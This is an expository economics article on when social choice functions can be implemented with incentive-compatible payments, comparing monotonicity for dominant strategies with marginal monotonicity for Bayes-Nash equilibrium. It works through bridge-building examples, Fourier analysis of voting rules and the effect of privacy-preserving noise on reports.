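# Monotonicity conditions for implementable social choice functions in dominant strategies and in Bayes-Nash equilibrium

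## Social choice functions, payments and honest reporting

A social choice function is a rule that turns people's private preferences into a collective decision. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to carry out such a rule when people may gain by misreporting their preferences. A social choice function is *implementable* if some system of payments makes honest reporting the best policy for everyone. Monotonicity conditions are tests for implementability that depend only on the function, not on the payments. The stronger conditions apply to dominant strategies, where honesty is best whatever the others report, and the weaker ones to Bayes-Nash equilibrium, where honesty is best on average, given what the others are likely to report if they are honest.

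### A decision about a bridge

Suppose a planner must decide whether a town should build a bridge that costs 70 (in thousands of euros). Two residents, Ana and Ben, would use it. The bridge is worth either 20 or 60 to each of them, with equal probability, and each knows only their own value. The planner wants to build whenever the two values together exceed the cost, which happens unless both values are 20.

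The planner can ask residents what the bridge is worth to them, but their answers depend on how the planner will use them. If the residents pay nothing, each does best to answer 60, since a high answer can only help to get a free bridge. If each pays whatever they say the bridge is worth, Ana may value it at 60 and still answer 20, hoping that Ben's answer will be high enough to get it built. The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that such understatement would defeat any scheme for public goods, because people would "pretend to have less interest in a given collective activity" than they have. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, treats his conjecture as a classic problem of the field.

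Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a way around this problem in the early 1970s. In their scheme, the town builds if the reported values add up to more than the cost, and each resident then pays the cost minus what everyone else reported. If Ben reports 20, Ana's price is 50. If Ben reports 60, her price is 10. Her own report affects whether the town builds, but not her price. An honest report gets her the bridge exactly when it is worth more to her than the price, so she cannot gain by lying, whatever Ben reports. However, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes, the payments generally do not add up to the cost. When both values are 60, Ana and Ben pay 10 each, and the town has to find the other 50 elsewhere.

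### Types, rules and transfers

Some notation makes the problem precise. There are $n$ agents. Agent $i$ has a *type* $x_i$, the agent's private information, which here is simply the amount of money that the bridge is worth to that agent. The list of everyone's types is $x$, and $x_{-i}$ is the same list without agent $i$. A *social choice function*, or rule, $f$ assigns a decision to every possible list of reported types: $f(x)=1$ if the town builds and $f(x)=0$ if it does not. A value in between stands for a lottery, with $f(x)$ as the probability of building. The *transfer* $t_i(x)$ is the money that agent $i$ pays to the planner, and it is negative if the agent receives money. An agent's utility is then

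$$u_i = x_i\, f(x) - t_i(x).$$

Utility of this form, the value of the outcome minus the payment, is *quasi-linear*. It assumes that there are no income effects, meaning that how much Ana would give for the bridge does not depend on how much money she has left. This is a fair approximation only when the sums are small relative to her income. The formula also assumes that the bridge's value to Ana depends only on her own type. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, uses a painting to distinguish this case from one in which other people's information matters. Learning how much one bidder enjoys looking at the painting would not change how much the others enjoy it, but learning that he suspects it is a copy would make them revise what they are willing to pay.

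The results that follow depend heavily on quasi-linearity. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that only trivial procedures can guarantee every participant a dominant strategy when utilities may take any form. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed that, with three or more alternatives, honest reporting can be a dominant strategy in general only if one person dictates the result. Payments avoid this result because the planner knows in advance that everyone likes money and trades it against the decision at a fixed rate. With only two alternatives, a majority vote gives voters no reason to lie and needs no money, but it counts only how many people favour each alternative and ignores whether the bridge is worth more to one resident than it costs two others.

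### Why it is enough to study honest reporting

The town's planner could hold a fund-raising campaign, an auction or several rounds of bargaining instead of asking for values. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, defined a mechanism broadly enough to cover all of these. In his definition, participants send messages, and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. A *direct mechanism* is the special case in which each message is a reported type, so it consists only of a rule $f$ and transfers $t_1,\dots,t_n$.

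According to the *revelation principle*, considering only this special case loses no generality, because for any equilibrium of any mechanism there is a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium and leads to the same outcomes. Suppose Ana and Ben make pledges, and the town builds and collects the money only if the pledges cover the cost of 70. In one equilibrium, a resident with a value of 60 pledges 35 and a resident with a value of 20 pledges 15, so the town builds only when both values are 60. Now suppose the planner instead asks for values and enters the corresponding pledges on the residents' behalf. If Ana could gain by reporting 20 when her value is 60, she could have gained by pledging 15 in the original campaign, so 35 would not have been her equilibrium pledge. As Myerson puts it, a bidder who gains by lying to the seller in the direct mechanism could have gained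 in the original one by "lying to himself".

Gibbard gave the first version of the principle, for dominant strategies, and several economists independently extended it to Bayes-Nash equilibrium in the late 1970s. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, prove both versions. The principle is useful even if no real town asks residents to report their valuations, because it reduces an unmanageable search over all conceivable games to a search over pairs of a rule and a set of transfers. If no direct mechanism with honest reporting can implement a given rule, no other mechanism can either.

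### The two incentive constraints

A direct mechanism is *dominant-strategy incentive compatible* if, for every agent $i$, every true type $x_i$, every false report $x_i'$ and every combination $x_{-i}$ of the others' reports,

$$x_i f(x_i,x_{-i}) - t_i(x_i,x_{-i}) \;\ge\; x_i f(x_i',x_{-i}) - t_i(x_i',x_{-i}).$$

The left side is the agent's payoff from reporting truthfully, and the right side is the payoff from lying. The true value $x_i$ multiplies $f$ on both sides because a lie changes the decision and the payment but not what the bridge is worth to the agent.

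The mechanism is *Bayes-Nash incentive compatible* if, for every agent $i$, every true type $x_i$ and every false report $x_i'$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[x_i f(x_i,x_{-i}) - t_i(x_i,x_{-i}) \,\big|\, x_i\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[x_i f(x_i',x_{-i}) - t_i(x_i',x_{-i}) \,\big|\, x_i\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the other agents' types, given what agent $i$ knows and assuming the others report honestly. Pourbabaee and Echenique (2023), in *Binary Mechanisms under Privacy-Preserving Noise*, set out both constraints for a yes-or-no public good and identify this average as the difference between them. The dominant-strategy inequality has to hold for each value of $x_{-i}$, while the Bayes-Nash inequality only has to hold on average over those values.

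The dominant-strategy constraint implies the Bayes-Nash constraint. For any true type and any lie, the dominant-strategy constraint gives one inequality for each combination of the others' types. Weighting each inequality by the probability of its combination and adding them up gives the Bayes-Nash inequality. The converse fails because honesty can be better on average even when lying is better for some combinations of the others' types. However, Dasgupta and colleagues show that if honest reporting is an equilibrium of a mechanism under every probability distribution, the mechanism must also satisfy the dominant-strategy constraint.

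The case of Ana and Ben is an example of the gap. The rule is still to build whenever the reports total more than 70, but each of Ana's Clarke-Groves payments is replaced by its average over Ben's two equally likely types.

| Ana reports | Ben reports | Town builds? | Ana's Clarke-Groves payment | Ana's averaged payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | yes | 10 | 30 |
| 60 | 20 | yes | 50 | 30 |
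| 20 | 60 | yes | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | no | 0 | 5 |

Under the averaged payments, if Ana's value is 60, she gets $60-30=30$ by reporting truthfully. If she reports 20, she has the bridge half the time and pays 5, which gives $30-5=25$. If her value is 20, she gets $10-5=5$ by reporting truthfully and $20-30=-10$ by reporting 60. Honesty is therefore best on average for both types. But if Ana's value is 60 and she learns that Ben has also reported 60, she knows the town will build the bridge whatever she reports, and reporting 20 saves her 25. The averaged payments therefore satisfy the Bayes-Nash constraint but violate the dominant-strategy one. Incentive compatibility depends on the payments as well as the rule, whereas implementability requires only that suitable payments exist. The rule is implementable in both senses because the Clarke-Groves payments satisfy both constraints.

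The last row of the table also shows that Ana sometimes pays 5 for a bridge that the town does not build. She would agree to take part in such a scheme only if it met the *participation constraint*, which requires that an agent do at least as well inside the mechanism as outside it. Pourbabaee and Echenique include this constraint in their definition of implementability, but treating it separately is simpler. A flat subsidy to Ana, the same whatever she reports, makes participation more attractive. It leaves both incentive constraints unchanged, because it adds the same amount to each side, but it does affect the planner's budget.

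### Beliefs and the interim probability

Averaging over Ben's types requires probabilities. The standard assumption is that the planner and all the agents share a *prior*, meaning that they start from the same probability distribution over types, and that each agent then learns their own type. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that this agreement could come about if the planner publishes the historical frequencies. The Bayes-Nash constraint, unlike the dominant-strategy constraint, depends on this distribution.

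A second standard assumption is *independence*. Ana's own value tells her nothing about Ben's, so she attaches the same probabilities to his types whether hers is 20 or 60. The assumption would fail if, say, both values rose whenever a large employer opened on the far bank. Where it holds, the Bayes-Nash constraint takes a much simpler form. Let

$$\bar f_i(x_i') = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_i',x_{-i})\big]$$

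be the probability that the town builds when agent $i$ reports $x_i'$ and the others are honest. This is the *interim probability*. The word "interim" refers to the moment when an agent knows their own type and does not yet know the others'. Myerson uses the same quantity in his theory of auctions, where it is a bidder's chance of winning the object given the bidder's own value. Write $\bar t_i(x_i')$ for the average payment that goes with the same report. The constraint becomes

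$$x_i \bar f_i(x_i) - \bar t_i(x_i) \;\ge\; x_i \bar f_i(x_i') - \bar t_i(x_i').$$

The other agents' individual reports no longer appear. Agent $i$ faces a menu in which each possible report gives a chance of the bridge at an expected price. Ana's menu has two items: the bridge for sure at 30, or a half chance of it at 5. She prefers the first if her value is 60 and the second if it is 20, so honest reporting means choosing the item meant for her value. The menu is the same for both values because types are independent. If types were correlated, Ana's beliefs about Ben would depend on her own value, and the same report would give her different chances and expected prices at different values.

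The dominant-strategy constraint also describes menus, but Ana faces a separate menu for each report Ben might make. Under the Clarke-Groves payments, when Ben reports 20, Ana can have the bridge for 50 or no bridge for 0. When he reports 60, she gets the bridge for 10 whichever of her two reports she makes. Her honest report must be a best choice from every menu.

### Can the rule alone settle the matter?

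A planner usually cares about the decision and regards the payments as a means to it. This raises the question of whether we can tell from $f$ alone if suitable payments exist. Checking the definition directly is hard because it requires only that some transfers satisfy a long list of inequalities. With ten residents and two possible values each, a transfer schedule for one resident contains 1,024 numbers, and showing that one schedule fails does not rule out the others.

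A test that refers only to $f$ would make this search unnecessary. Such tests exist for yes-or-no decisions. The test for dominant strategies is that a higher report never lowers the chance of building, whatever the others report. The test for Bayes-Nash equilibrium is that a higher report never lowers the interim probability of building, which Pourbabaee and Echenique call marginal monotonicity.

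### Maskin monotonicity and Bayesian monotonicity

Two other conditions in the literature have confusingly similar names. Both belong to the theory of *full implementation*, which requires every equilibrium of a mechanism to give an outcome consistent with the rule. This is harder to achieve than incentive compatibility, which ensures that honest reporting is an equilibrium, though the same mechanism may have other equilibria with worse outcomes.

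Maskin monotonicity is the condition for the case in which the participants know one another's preferences but the planner does not. Suppose a rule selects alternative $a$, and preferences then change without $a$ falling relative to any other alternative in anyone's ranking. The rule must still select $a$. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives an example in which plurality rule violates this condition. Three of seven voters rank $a$ first, $b$ second and $c$ third; two rank them $b$, $a$, $c$; and two rank them $c$, $b$, $a$. Alternative $a$ wins with three first places. If the last two voters change their ranking to $b$, $a$, $c$, then $a$ has risen above $c$ in their rankings and fallen in nobody's, yet $b$ wins with four first places.

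To see why the condition is necessary, suppose a Nash equilibrium produces $a$. By changing their own message, each participant can reach only alternatives they like no better than $a$. This remains true if preferences change without $a$ falling in anyone's ranking, so the same messages are still an equilibrium and $a$ must still count as acceptable. Maskin (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, proves that the condition is also sufficient if there are at least three participants and no single person can veto an alternative that everyone else ranks top.

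Maskin monotonicity does not determine whether honesty is a dominant strategy. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example with three voters and two options in which the rule selects $b$ if at least two voters strictly prefer it and $a$ otherwise. No voter ever gains by lying, so the rule passes the dominant-strategy test, but it fails Maskin monotonicity. Suppose $b$ wins by two votes to one, and then one of its supporters becomes indifferent. Under the definition, $b$ has not fallen behind $a$ in anyone's ranking, so it should still win, yet the rule switches to $a$. The rule also has a bad equilibrium in which all three voters prefer $b$ but report a preference for $a$. No voter can change the result alone, so $a$ wins. The example depends on indifference and on there being only two options to report on, but it shows that passing one test does not mean passing the other. The two theories also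 treat payments differently. In full implementation, an "alternative" is a complete description of the outcome, including who pays what, whereas the rule $f$ for the bridge fixes only the decision and leaves the payments open.

Bayesian monotonicity extends Maskin's idea to participants who know only their own types. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, state it in terms of deceptions, which are plans that tell each type of each agent which type to imitate. For example, Ana and Ben might both report 20 whatever their values, so that the town never builds. Whenever a deception would lead to outcomes the planner does not want, the condition requires that some agent be able to object. This means that an alternative arrangement exists, dependent only on the others' reports, that this agent would never prefer to the rule's own outcome if everyone were honest, but that at least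 one type of the agent would strictly prefer under the deception. The planner can then offer the arrangement as a standing option, because the agent has no reason to choose it when everyone is honest.

Maskin and Sjostrom list incentive compatibility and Bayesian monotonicity as separate necessary conditions for full implementation in Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Marginal monotonicity is relevant only to incentive compatibility. Bayesian monotonicity is often only a small obstacle in settings like that of the bridge. Maskin and Sjostrom cite a 1993 result by Hitoshi Matsushima that it is a very weak condition when utility is quasi-linear and the planner can use lotteries.

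## Two types and a yes-or-no decision

Both tests are easiest to prove when each agent has only two possible types, as in the model that Pourbabaee and Echenique use. A town decides whether to provide a public good, and agent $i$'s type $x_i$ is either $-1$ or $+1$. The two types are equally likely, and the agents' types are independent. The rule $f$ is always 1 or 0, with no lotteries. The good is worth

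$$\frac{b+x_i}{2}$$

to agent $i$. The number $b$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how far preferences lean towards the good. If $b=0$, the good is worth $1/2$ to a high type ($+1$) and $-1/2$ to a low type ($-1$), who would rather the town did not build. If $b=1$, the values are 1 and 0, so low types do not care either way. The gap between the two values is 1 whatever $b$ is. Reporting $+1$ amounts to saying yes to the good, and reporting $-1$ to saying no.

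Pourbabaee and Echenique first circulated their paper in January 2023 and published it in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2025. The original version states two characterisations side by side. A social choice function is implementable in dominant strategies if and only if it is *monotone*, which means that for every agent $i$ and every combination $x_{-i}$ of the others' reports,

$$f(+1,x_{-i}) \ge f(-1,x_{-i}).$$

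It is implementable in Bayes-Nash equilibrium if and only if it satisfies *marginal monotonicity*, which means that for every agent $i$,

$$\bar f_i(+1) \ge \bar f_i(-1),$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the interim probability of building. With ten agents, monotonicity consists of 5,120 inequalities and marginal monotonicity of only ten, each of which is an average of 512 of the others. A monotone rule is therefore always marginally monotone.

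The name "marginal monotonicity" comes from this paper, but Myerson had already used the condition in his theory of auctions in 1981. Economists usually state it by saying that the interim allocation is non-decreasing. Lang and Mishra (2022), in *Symmetric reduced form voting*, apply it to votes between two alternatives, $a$ and $b$. They write it as $Q(a)\ge Q(b)$, where $Q(x)$ is the chance that $a$ wins given that a particular voter supports $x$.

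### The extra charge for saying yes

To prove the result for dominant strategies, take one agent $i$ and hold the others' reports fixed. Let

$$\Delta f = f(+1,x_{-i})-f(-1,x_{-i}), \qquad \Delta t = t_i(+1,x_{-i})-t_i(-1,x_{-i}).$$

Here $\Delta f$ is the effect on the decision of saying yes instead of no, and $\Delta t$ is the extra charge for saying yes. A high type does best to be honest if

$$\tfrac{b+1}{2}f(+1,x_{-i})-t_i(+1,x_{-i}) \;\ge\; \tfrac{b+1}{2}f(-1,x_{-i})-t_i(-1,x_{-i}),$$

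which rearranges to $\Delta t \le \frac{b+1}{2}\Delta f$. The extra charge must not exceed what the change in the decision is worth to a high type, or high types would say no to save money. A low type does best to be honest if

$$\tfrac{b-1}{2}f(-1,x_{-i})-t_i(-1,x_{-i}) \;\ge\; \tfrac{b-1}{2}f(+1,x_{-i})-t_i(+1,x_{-i}),$$

which rearranges to $\Delta t \ge \frac{b-1}{2}\Delta f$. If the extra charge were lower than this, low types would say yes as well. Honesty is therefore best for both types exactly when

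$$\frac{b-1}{2}\,\Delta f \;\le\; \Delta t \;\le\; \frac{b+1}{2}\,\Delta f.$$

Monotonicity follows from adding the high type's constraint to the low type's. Each payment appears once on the left and once on the right, so the payments cancel, and what remains is

$$\left(\frac{b+1}{2}-\frac{b-1}{2}\right)\Delta f = \Delta f \ge 0.$$

If saying yes ever stopped the town from building, no payments could make honesty a dominant strategy. The planner would have to compensate high types for saying yes, because they would lose the good. But low types lose less when the town does not build, so any compensation large enough for high types would also tempt low types to say yes.

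The argument for Bayes-Nash equilibrium is the same, with averages in place of the individual values. Because types are independent, both types choose from the same menu, and honesty is best on average exactly when

$$\frac{b-1}{2}\big(\bar f_i(+1)-\bar f_i(-1)\big) \;\le\; \bar t_i(+1)-\bar t_i(-1) \;\le\; \frac{b+1}{2}\big(\bar f_i(+1)-\bar f_i(-1)\big).$$

The upper limit is at least as large as the lower one only if $\bar f_i(+1)\ge\bar f_i(-1)$, so marginal monotonicity is necessary.

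The same derivation works for any high value $v_H$ and low value $v_L$, not only $(b+1)/2$ and $(b-1)/2$. The extra charge must lie between $v_L$ times and $v_H$ times the change in the chance of building. In the example of Ana and Ben, reporting 60 instead of 20 raises Ana's chance of getting the bridge from $1/2$ to 1, so her average payment must rise by between 10 and 30. Under the averaged payments, it rises by 25. But if Ben has reported 60, the town builds whatever Ana reports, so both limits are zero. The extra charge of 25 exceeds them, so Ana would then lie.

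### Payments that satisfy the bounds

To prove the converse, take any monotone rule and let the planner charge nothing for a no and $c\,\Delta f$ for a yes, where $c$ is any number from $\frac{b-1}{2}$ to $\frac{b+1}{2}$. Since $\Delta f$ is never negative, this charge satisfies the two-sided bound for every combination of the others' reports, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

For a rule that is only marginally monotone, the planner can charge each agent according to that agent's own report alone. A no costs nothing, and a yes costs

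$$c\,\big(\bar f_i(+1)-\bar f_i(-1)\big).$$

The charge does not depend on the others' reports, so it is also the agent's expected payment, and it satisfies the bound on averages. If reporting yes strictly raises the interim probability and $c$ is strictly between its two limits, both types strictly prefer to report truthfully.

Pourbabaee and Echenique use a more elaborate construction, in which payments depend only on the total number of yeses. That total can be any whole number from 0 to $n$, so there are $n+1$ payments to choose and only two linear equations to satisfy, one for the average payment after a yes and one for the average payment after a no. They show that a solution always exists, though charging each person by their own report avoids the need to solve these equations.

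Participation may also require a flat subsidy. But if $b=1$ and $c$ is between 0 and 1, agents who know only their own types will take part without a subsidy under the scheme that charges by own report. A low type values the good at zero and pays nothing, and a high type pays no more on average than the increase in the chance of the good is worth. These payments may not raise the most revenue.

Since $b$ lies between 0 and 1, the good is never worth less than zero to a high type or more than zero to a low type. An extra charge of zero therefore always satisfies the bounds for a rule that passes the relevant test. Under such a rule, the planner can ask agents to report their types and charge nobody, and no agent gains by lying. So charging money does not make any additional rules incentive compatible in this model. It matters only for participation and revenue. Ana's values of 20 and 60, by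 contrast, are both positive, so a free bridge gives her a reason to exaggerate.

This explains why Lang and Mishra get the same condition in a model without payments. Each of their voters strictly prefers one of the two alternatives. If a supporter of $a$ gets utility $u(a)$ from $a$ and $u(b)$ from $b$, then voting honestly instead of lying changes that voter's expected utility by $\big(u(a)-u(b)\big)\big(Q(a)-Q(b)\big)$. The first factor is positive, so the sign of the change depends only on the second factor and not on how strongly the voter prefers $a$. The same calculation for a supporter of $b$ gives the same condition.

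### Four rules

Some examples with $b=1$ show how the two conditions differ. Suppose three residents vote on a bridge that is worth 1 or 0 to each of them. Each resident expects the other two to cast 0, 1 or 2 yes votes with probabilities $1/4$, $1/2$ and $1/4$, respectively. The table covers three rules for this town and one for a town with two residents. The second column gives the effect $\Delta f$ of a resident's yes vote, where $+1$ means it makes the town build and $-1$ means it stops the town from building.

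| The town builds if | Effect of a yes when 0, 1 or 2 others say yes | Chance of building after a yes | Chance of building after a no | Marginally monotone? | Monotone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least two of three say yes | 0, +1, 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | yes | yes |
| exactly two of three say yes | 0, +1, −1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | yes | no |
| exactly one of three says yes | +1, −1, 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | no | no |
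| both of two residents agree | −1, +1 (only one other) | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes | no |

Under majority rule, the planner builds when at least two of the three residents say yes. A yes never stops the project, so honesty is a dominant strategy without payments. The planner can also charge a resident any amount from 0 to 1 for a yes, but only when the other two disagree, so that the resident's own report decides the outcome.

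Building the bridge when exactly two residents say yes is odd, since a third yes would stop the project, but this rule separates the two conditions. A yes raises the chance of building from $1/4$ to $1/2$, so the extra charge for a yes can be anything from 0 to $1/4$. Suppose it is $1/8$. On average, a resident who values the bridge at 1 gets $1/2-1/8=3/8$ from an honest yes and $1/4$ from a no. A resident who values it at 0 gets 0 from an honest no and $-1/8$ from a yes, so honesty is strictly best on average for both.

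However, a resident who wants the bridge and knows that the other two have said yes would lie, because a third yes would stop the bridge and cost the resident $1/8$, while a no would get the bridge for free. Different payments cannot solve this problem. The planner would have to pay the resident at least 1 for an honest yes, and a resident who does not care about the bridge would then also say yes to collect the money.

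Payments that depend only on the number of yeses, like those Pourbabaee and Echenique construct, can produce the same averages. For example, each resident could pay $1/2$ if all three say yes and nothing otherwise. The other two both say yes a quarter of the time, so a yes again costs $1/8$ on average. The residents then pay only when the town does not build. They might well resent this afterwards, even if they were willing to take part beforehand.

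If the town builds when exactly one resident says yes, saying yes lowers the chance of building from $1/2$ to $1/4$. High types would need an average reward of at least $1/4$ to say yes, but any average reward would lead low types to say yes too, because they lose nothing when the town does not build. So no payments make honesty an equilibrium, even if it only has to be best on average over the other residents' types.

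In the town with two residents, building the bridge when they agree requires no payments in Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Whatever a resident reports, the other agrees half the time, so the resident does equally well by lying or being honest. The upper and lower limits on the extra charge for a yes are both zero, so the planner cannot make honesty strictly best, and even a small average charge for a yes would make every high type say no. In dominant strategies, no payments can implement this rule. If the other resident says no, switching from no to yes stops the bridge from being built, which violates monotonicity.

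How common is the gap between the conditions? For three residents, let $q(m)$ be 1 if the town builds when there are $m$ yeses and 0 if it does not. There are 16 such rules, all of which treat the residents alike. Working out the averages gives

$$\bar f_i(+1)-\bar f_i(-1)=\frac{q(3)+q(2)-q(1)-q(0)}{4}.$$

A rule is therefore marginally monotone if it builds for at least as many of the totals 2 and 3 as of the totals 0 and 1. Eleven of the 16 rules are marginally monotone, but only five are monotone: the rule that never builds, and the four that build when the number of yeses reaches a threshold of 0, 1, 2 or 3.

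The formula also shows that, with three residents, any rule that builds when everyone says yes and does not build when everyone says no is marginally monotone. Lang and Mishra prove this for any probability of a yes, as long as it is the same for all voters and their types are independent. One such rule is to build when the number of yeses is one or three. The chance of building is then $1/2$ whether a voter says yes or no, as in the two-resident town. With four residents, such a rule may not be marginally monotone. If the town builds when there are one or four yeses, a voter who says yes instead of no lowers the chance of building from $3/8$ to $1/4$.

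Lang and Mishra also show that every rule of this kind that is marginally monotone but not monotone has the same interim probabilities as some monotone rule, which may use a lottery and may build in different circumstances. For the rule that builds at one or three yeses, they show that no monotone rule with the same interim probabilities respects unanimity.

### How often a yes helps and how often it hurts

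Pourbabaee and Echenique also express marginal monotonicity in terms of Fourier analysis, which for functions of this kind amounts to writing a rule as a polynomial. As O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, explain, every function of variables that take the values $-1$ and $+1$ has exactly one expression as a polynomial in which no variable appears squared or to a higher power. Higher powers are unnecessary because $x_i^2=1$. For example, majority rule for three residents is

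$$f(x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac14(x_1+x_2+x_3)-\tfrac14x_1x_2x_3.$$

If all three say yes, this gives $\frac12+\frac34-\frac14=1$. The rule that builds when exactly two say yes is

$$f(x)=\tfrac38+\tfrac18(x_1+x_2+x_3)-\tfrac18(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3)-\tfrac38x_1x_2x_3.$$

The numbers in front of the products are the *Fourier coefficients*. The coefficient of a product is the average value of $f(x)$ times that product over all combinations of types. A *degree-1* coefficient is one that multiplies a single variable, so the one for $x_i$ is the average of $f(x)\,x_i$. Half the time $x_i$ is $+1$ and half the time it is $-1$, which gives

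$$\hat f(\{i\})=\mathbb E[f(x)\,x_i]=\frac{\bar f_i(+1)-\bar f_i(-1)}{2}.$$

Marginal monotonicity therefore holds exactly when every degree-1 coefficient is non-negative. These coefficients are $1/4$ for majority rule, $1/8$ for building when exactly two residents say yes, and $-1/8$ for building when exactly one does. In the two-resident town, the rule is $\frac12+\frac12x_1x_2$, so both degree-1 coefficients are zero. The terms with products of several variables describe how the effect of one resident's report depends on the others' reports. These terms average to zero over the others' reports, so they don't affect Bayes-Nash incentives.

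The same coefficient has a simple interpretation in terms of votes. Say that a yes *helps* if it makes the town build when it otherwise would not, and *hurts* if it stops the town from building when it otherwise would. Then

$$2\hat f(\{i\})=\Pr(\text{a yes helps})-\Pr(\text{a yes hurts}).$$

A rule is marginally monotone if every agent's yes helps at least as often as it hurts, and monotone if no agent's yes ever hurts. If the town builds at exactly two yeses, a resident's yes helps half the time and hurts a quarter of the time, so the rule is marginally monotone but not monotone. If it builds at exactly one, a yes helps a quarter of the time and hurts half the time, so the rule is neither.

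Adding the two probabilities instead of subtracting them gives the agent's *influence*, the chance that changing the agent's report would change the decision. Influence is never smaller than $2\hat f(\{i\})$, and the difference is twice the probability that a yes hurts. In the two-resident town, each resident's report always changes the decision, so influence is 1, but a yes helps and hurts equally often, so the coefficient is 0. An exercise in O'Donnell's textbook (2021), which uses outcomes of $-1$ and $+1$ instead of 0 and 1 and so doubles the coefficients, is to prove that a coefficient equals the influence in absolute value only if changes in that vote always push the outcome in the same direction. Bun (2022), in *Central Limit Theorem and Majority*, states the equality for monotone rules. Comparing the two quantities is therefore also a test for monotonicity.

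The difference between the two interim probabilities is also easy to estimate from data. In *Influence as soft sparsity*, Biau (2026) uses it to measure how much a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a patient smokes, matters for an outcome that each risk factor can only make more likely. An observer with records of many independent votes under the same rule could compare how often the town built after a resident's yes with how often it built after a no, without knowing what would have happened if the resident had voted differently. If votes are honest and follow the assumed distribution, this comparison is enough to estimate whether the rule is marginally monotone. Monotonicity is harder to check this way, because a yes may make building less likely only for rare combinations of votes.

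### When the planner receives noisy reports

Pourbabaee and Echenique developed their model to study privacy. In their full version, a randomising device independently flips each report with probability $\delta<1/2$ before it reaches the planner. If someone later holds a resident's recorded yes against them, for instance to justify a higher tax, the resident can say that the device flipped a no. This excuse is more credible when $\delta$ is larger. If $\delta=1/4$, the planner is three times as likely to receive a yes from a resident who said yes as from one who said no. Limits on this ratio are the basis of *differential privacy*, a standard for how much data may reveal about any one person. Survey researchers have used similar devices since the 1960s to ask about sensitive subjects.

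The flips affect the decision, but they do not affect incentive compatibility. An honest yes now reaches the planner as a yes with probability $1-\delta$ and as a no with probability $\delta$, and for a dishonest no these probabilities are reversed. The difference that the choice makes to the chance of building is therefore

$$\big[(1-\delta)\bar f_i(+1)+\delta\bar f_i(-1)\big]-\big[\delta\bar f_i(+1)+(1-\delta)\bar f_i(-1)\big]=(1-2\delta)\big(\bar f_i(+1)-\bar f_i(-1)\big).$$

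The difference in expected payments shrinks by the same factor, $1-2\delta$. Since this factor is positive and appears in every part of the two-sided bound, it cancels.

The flips in the other agents' reports also leave agent $i$'s interim probabilities unchanged. The other agents' true types are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and flipping some of them at random keeps the probabilities equal, so agent $i$ faces the same distribution of reports as before. This step would fail if one type were more common, because the flips would then bring the two frequencies closer together.

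Honesty is still best with noise, but the agent gains less from it. One example is the rule that builds when there are exactly two yeses and charges $1/8$ for a yes. Without noise, a high type gains $3/8-1/4=1/8$ by being honest. With $\delta=1/4$, an honest yes gives a $7/16$ chance of building at an expected price of $3/32$, and a dishonest no gives a $5/16$ chance at an expected price of $1/32$. The gain from honesty falls by half, to $11/32-9/32=1/16$. If $\delta$ were 0.45, the gain would be a tenth of the original, and a resident who found honesty even slightly inconvenient might not report honestly.

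The Fourier coefficients lead to the same conclusion. O'Donnell considers an election in which officials sometimes misrecord votes and shows that this noise multiplies each coefficient by $(1-2\delta)^k$, where $k$ is the number of variables in the product. A degree-1 coefficient shrinks by a factor of $1-2\delta$ but keeps its sign, so the noise doesn't change whether the rule is marginally monotone.

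For dominant strategies, the result depends on whether the others' reports are held fixed before or after any flips. Pourbabaee and Echenique hold them fixed after the flips, as the planner receives them, so the factor $1-2\delta$ cancels as before and monotonicity remains the test. Incentives can differ for a resident who knows only what the others said before any flips. Suppose the town builds only if the planner receives exactly two yeses, there are no payments, and the other two residents have said yes. An unflipped yes from the resident helps if the planner receives exactly one of the others' yeses, which happens with probability $2\delta(1-\delta)$, and hurts if the planner receives both, which happens with probability $(1-\delta)^2$. If $\delta$ is at least $1/3$, it helps at least as often as it hurts, so the resident no longer gains by lying.

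The drawback of noise is that it can change the decision. With three residents, majority rule and $\delta=1/4$, the flips change the decision in 19 of 64 cases on average. O'Donnell's formula for majority rule implies that this share approaches one third as the number of voters grows, so a larger town does not solve the problem. Pourbabaee and Echenique call the probability of a changed decision *noise sensitivity*, and their main results concern rules that keep it low while raising a given amount of revenue. For large populations, they find that the best rules set a threshold for the share of yeses, generally different from one half.

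Noise also reduces the total value that residents get from the good. For any rule, this expected surplus is

$$\frac{bn}{2}\,\mathbb E[f(x)]+\frac{1-2\delta}{2}\sum_{i=1}^n\hat f(\{i\}).$$

Under a marginally monotone rule, the coefficients in the sum are non-negative, so more noise never increases the surplus. For majority rule with three residents and $b=1$, the surplus falls from $9/8$ without noise to $15/16$ with $\delta=1/4$. The rule that builds when exactly one resident says yes has negative coefficients, so noise would increase its surplus if the residents were honest. Under that rule, the town tends to build when fewer people want the bridge, and the flips weaken this tendency.

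Pourbabaee and Echenique also consider residents who are unsure of their own preferences. Each resident observes a signal that matches their true type with probability $1-\delta$ and reports the signal, and the planner receives the report unchanged. The noise now affects what the good is worth to the person reporting. After a high signal its expected value is $\frac{b+1}{2}-\delta$, and after a low signal it is $\frac{b-1}{2}+\delta$. The extra charge for a yes must therefore satisfy

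$$\left(\frac{b-1}{2}+\delta\right)\big(\bar f_i(+1)-\bar f_i(-1)\big)\;\le\;\bar t_i(+1)-\bar t_i(-1)\;\le\;\left(\frac{b+1}{2}-\delta\right)\big(\bar f_i(+1)-\bar f_i(-1)\big).$$

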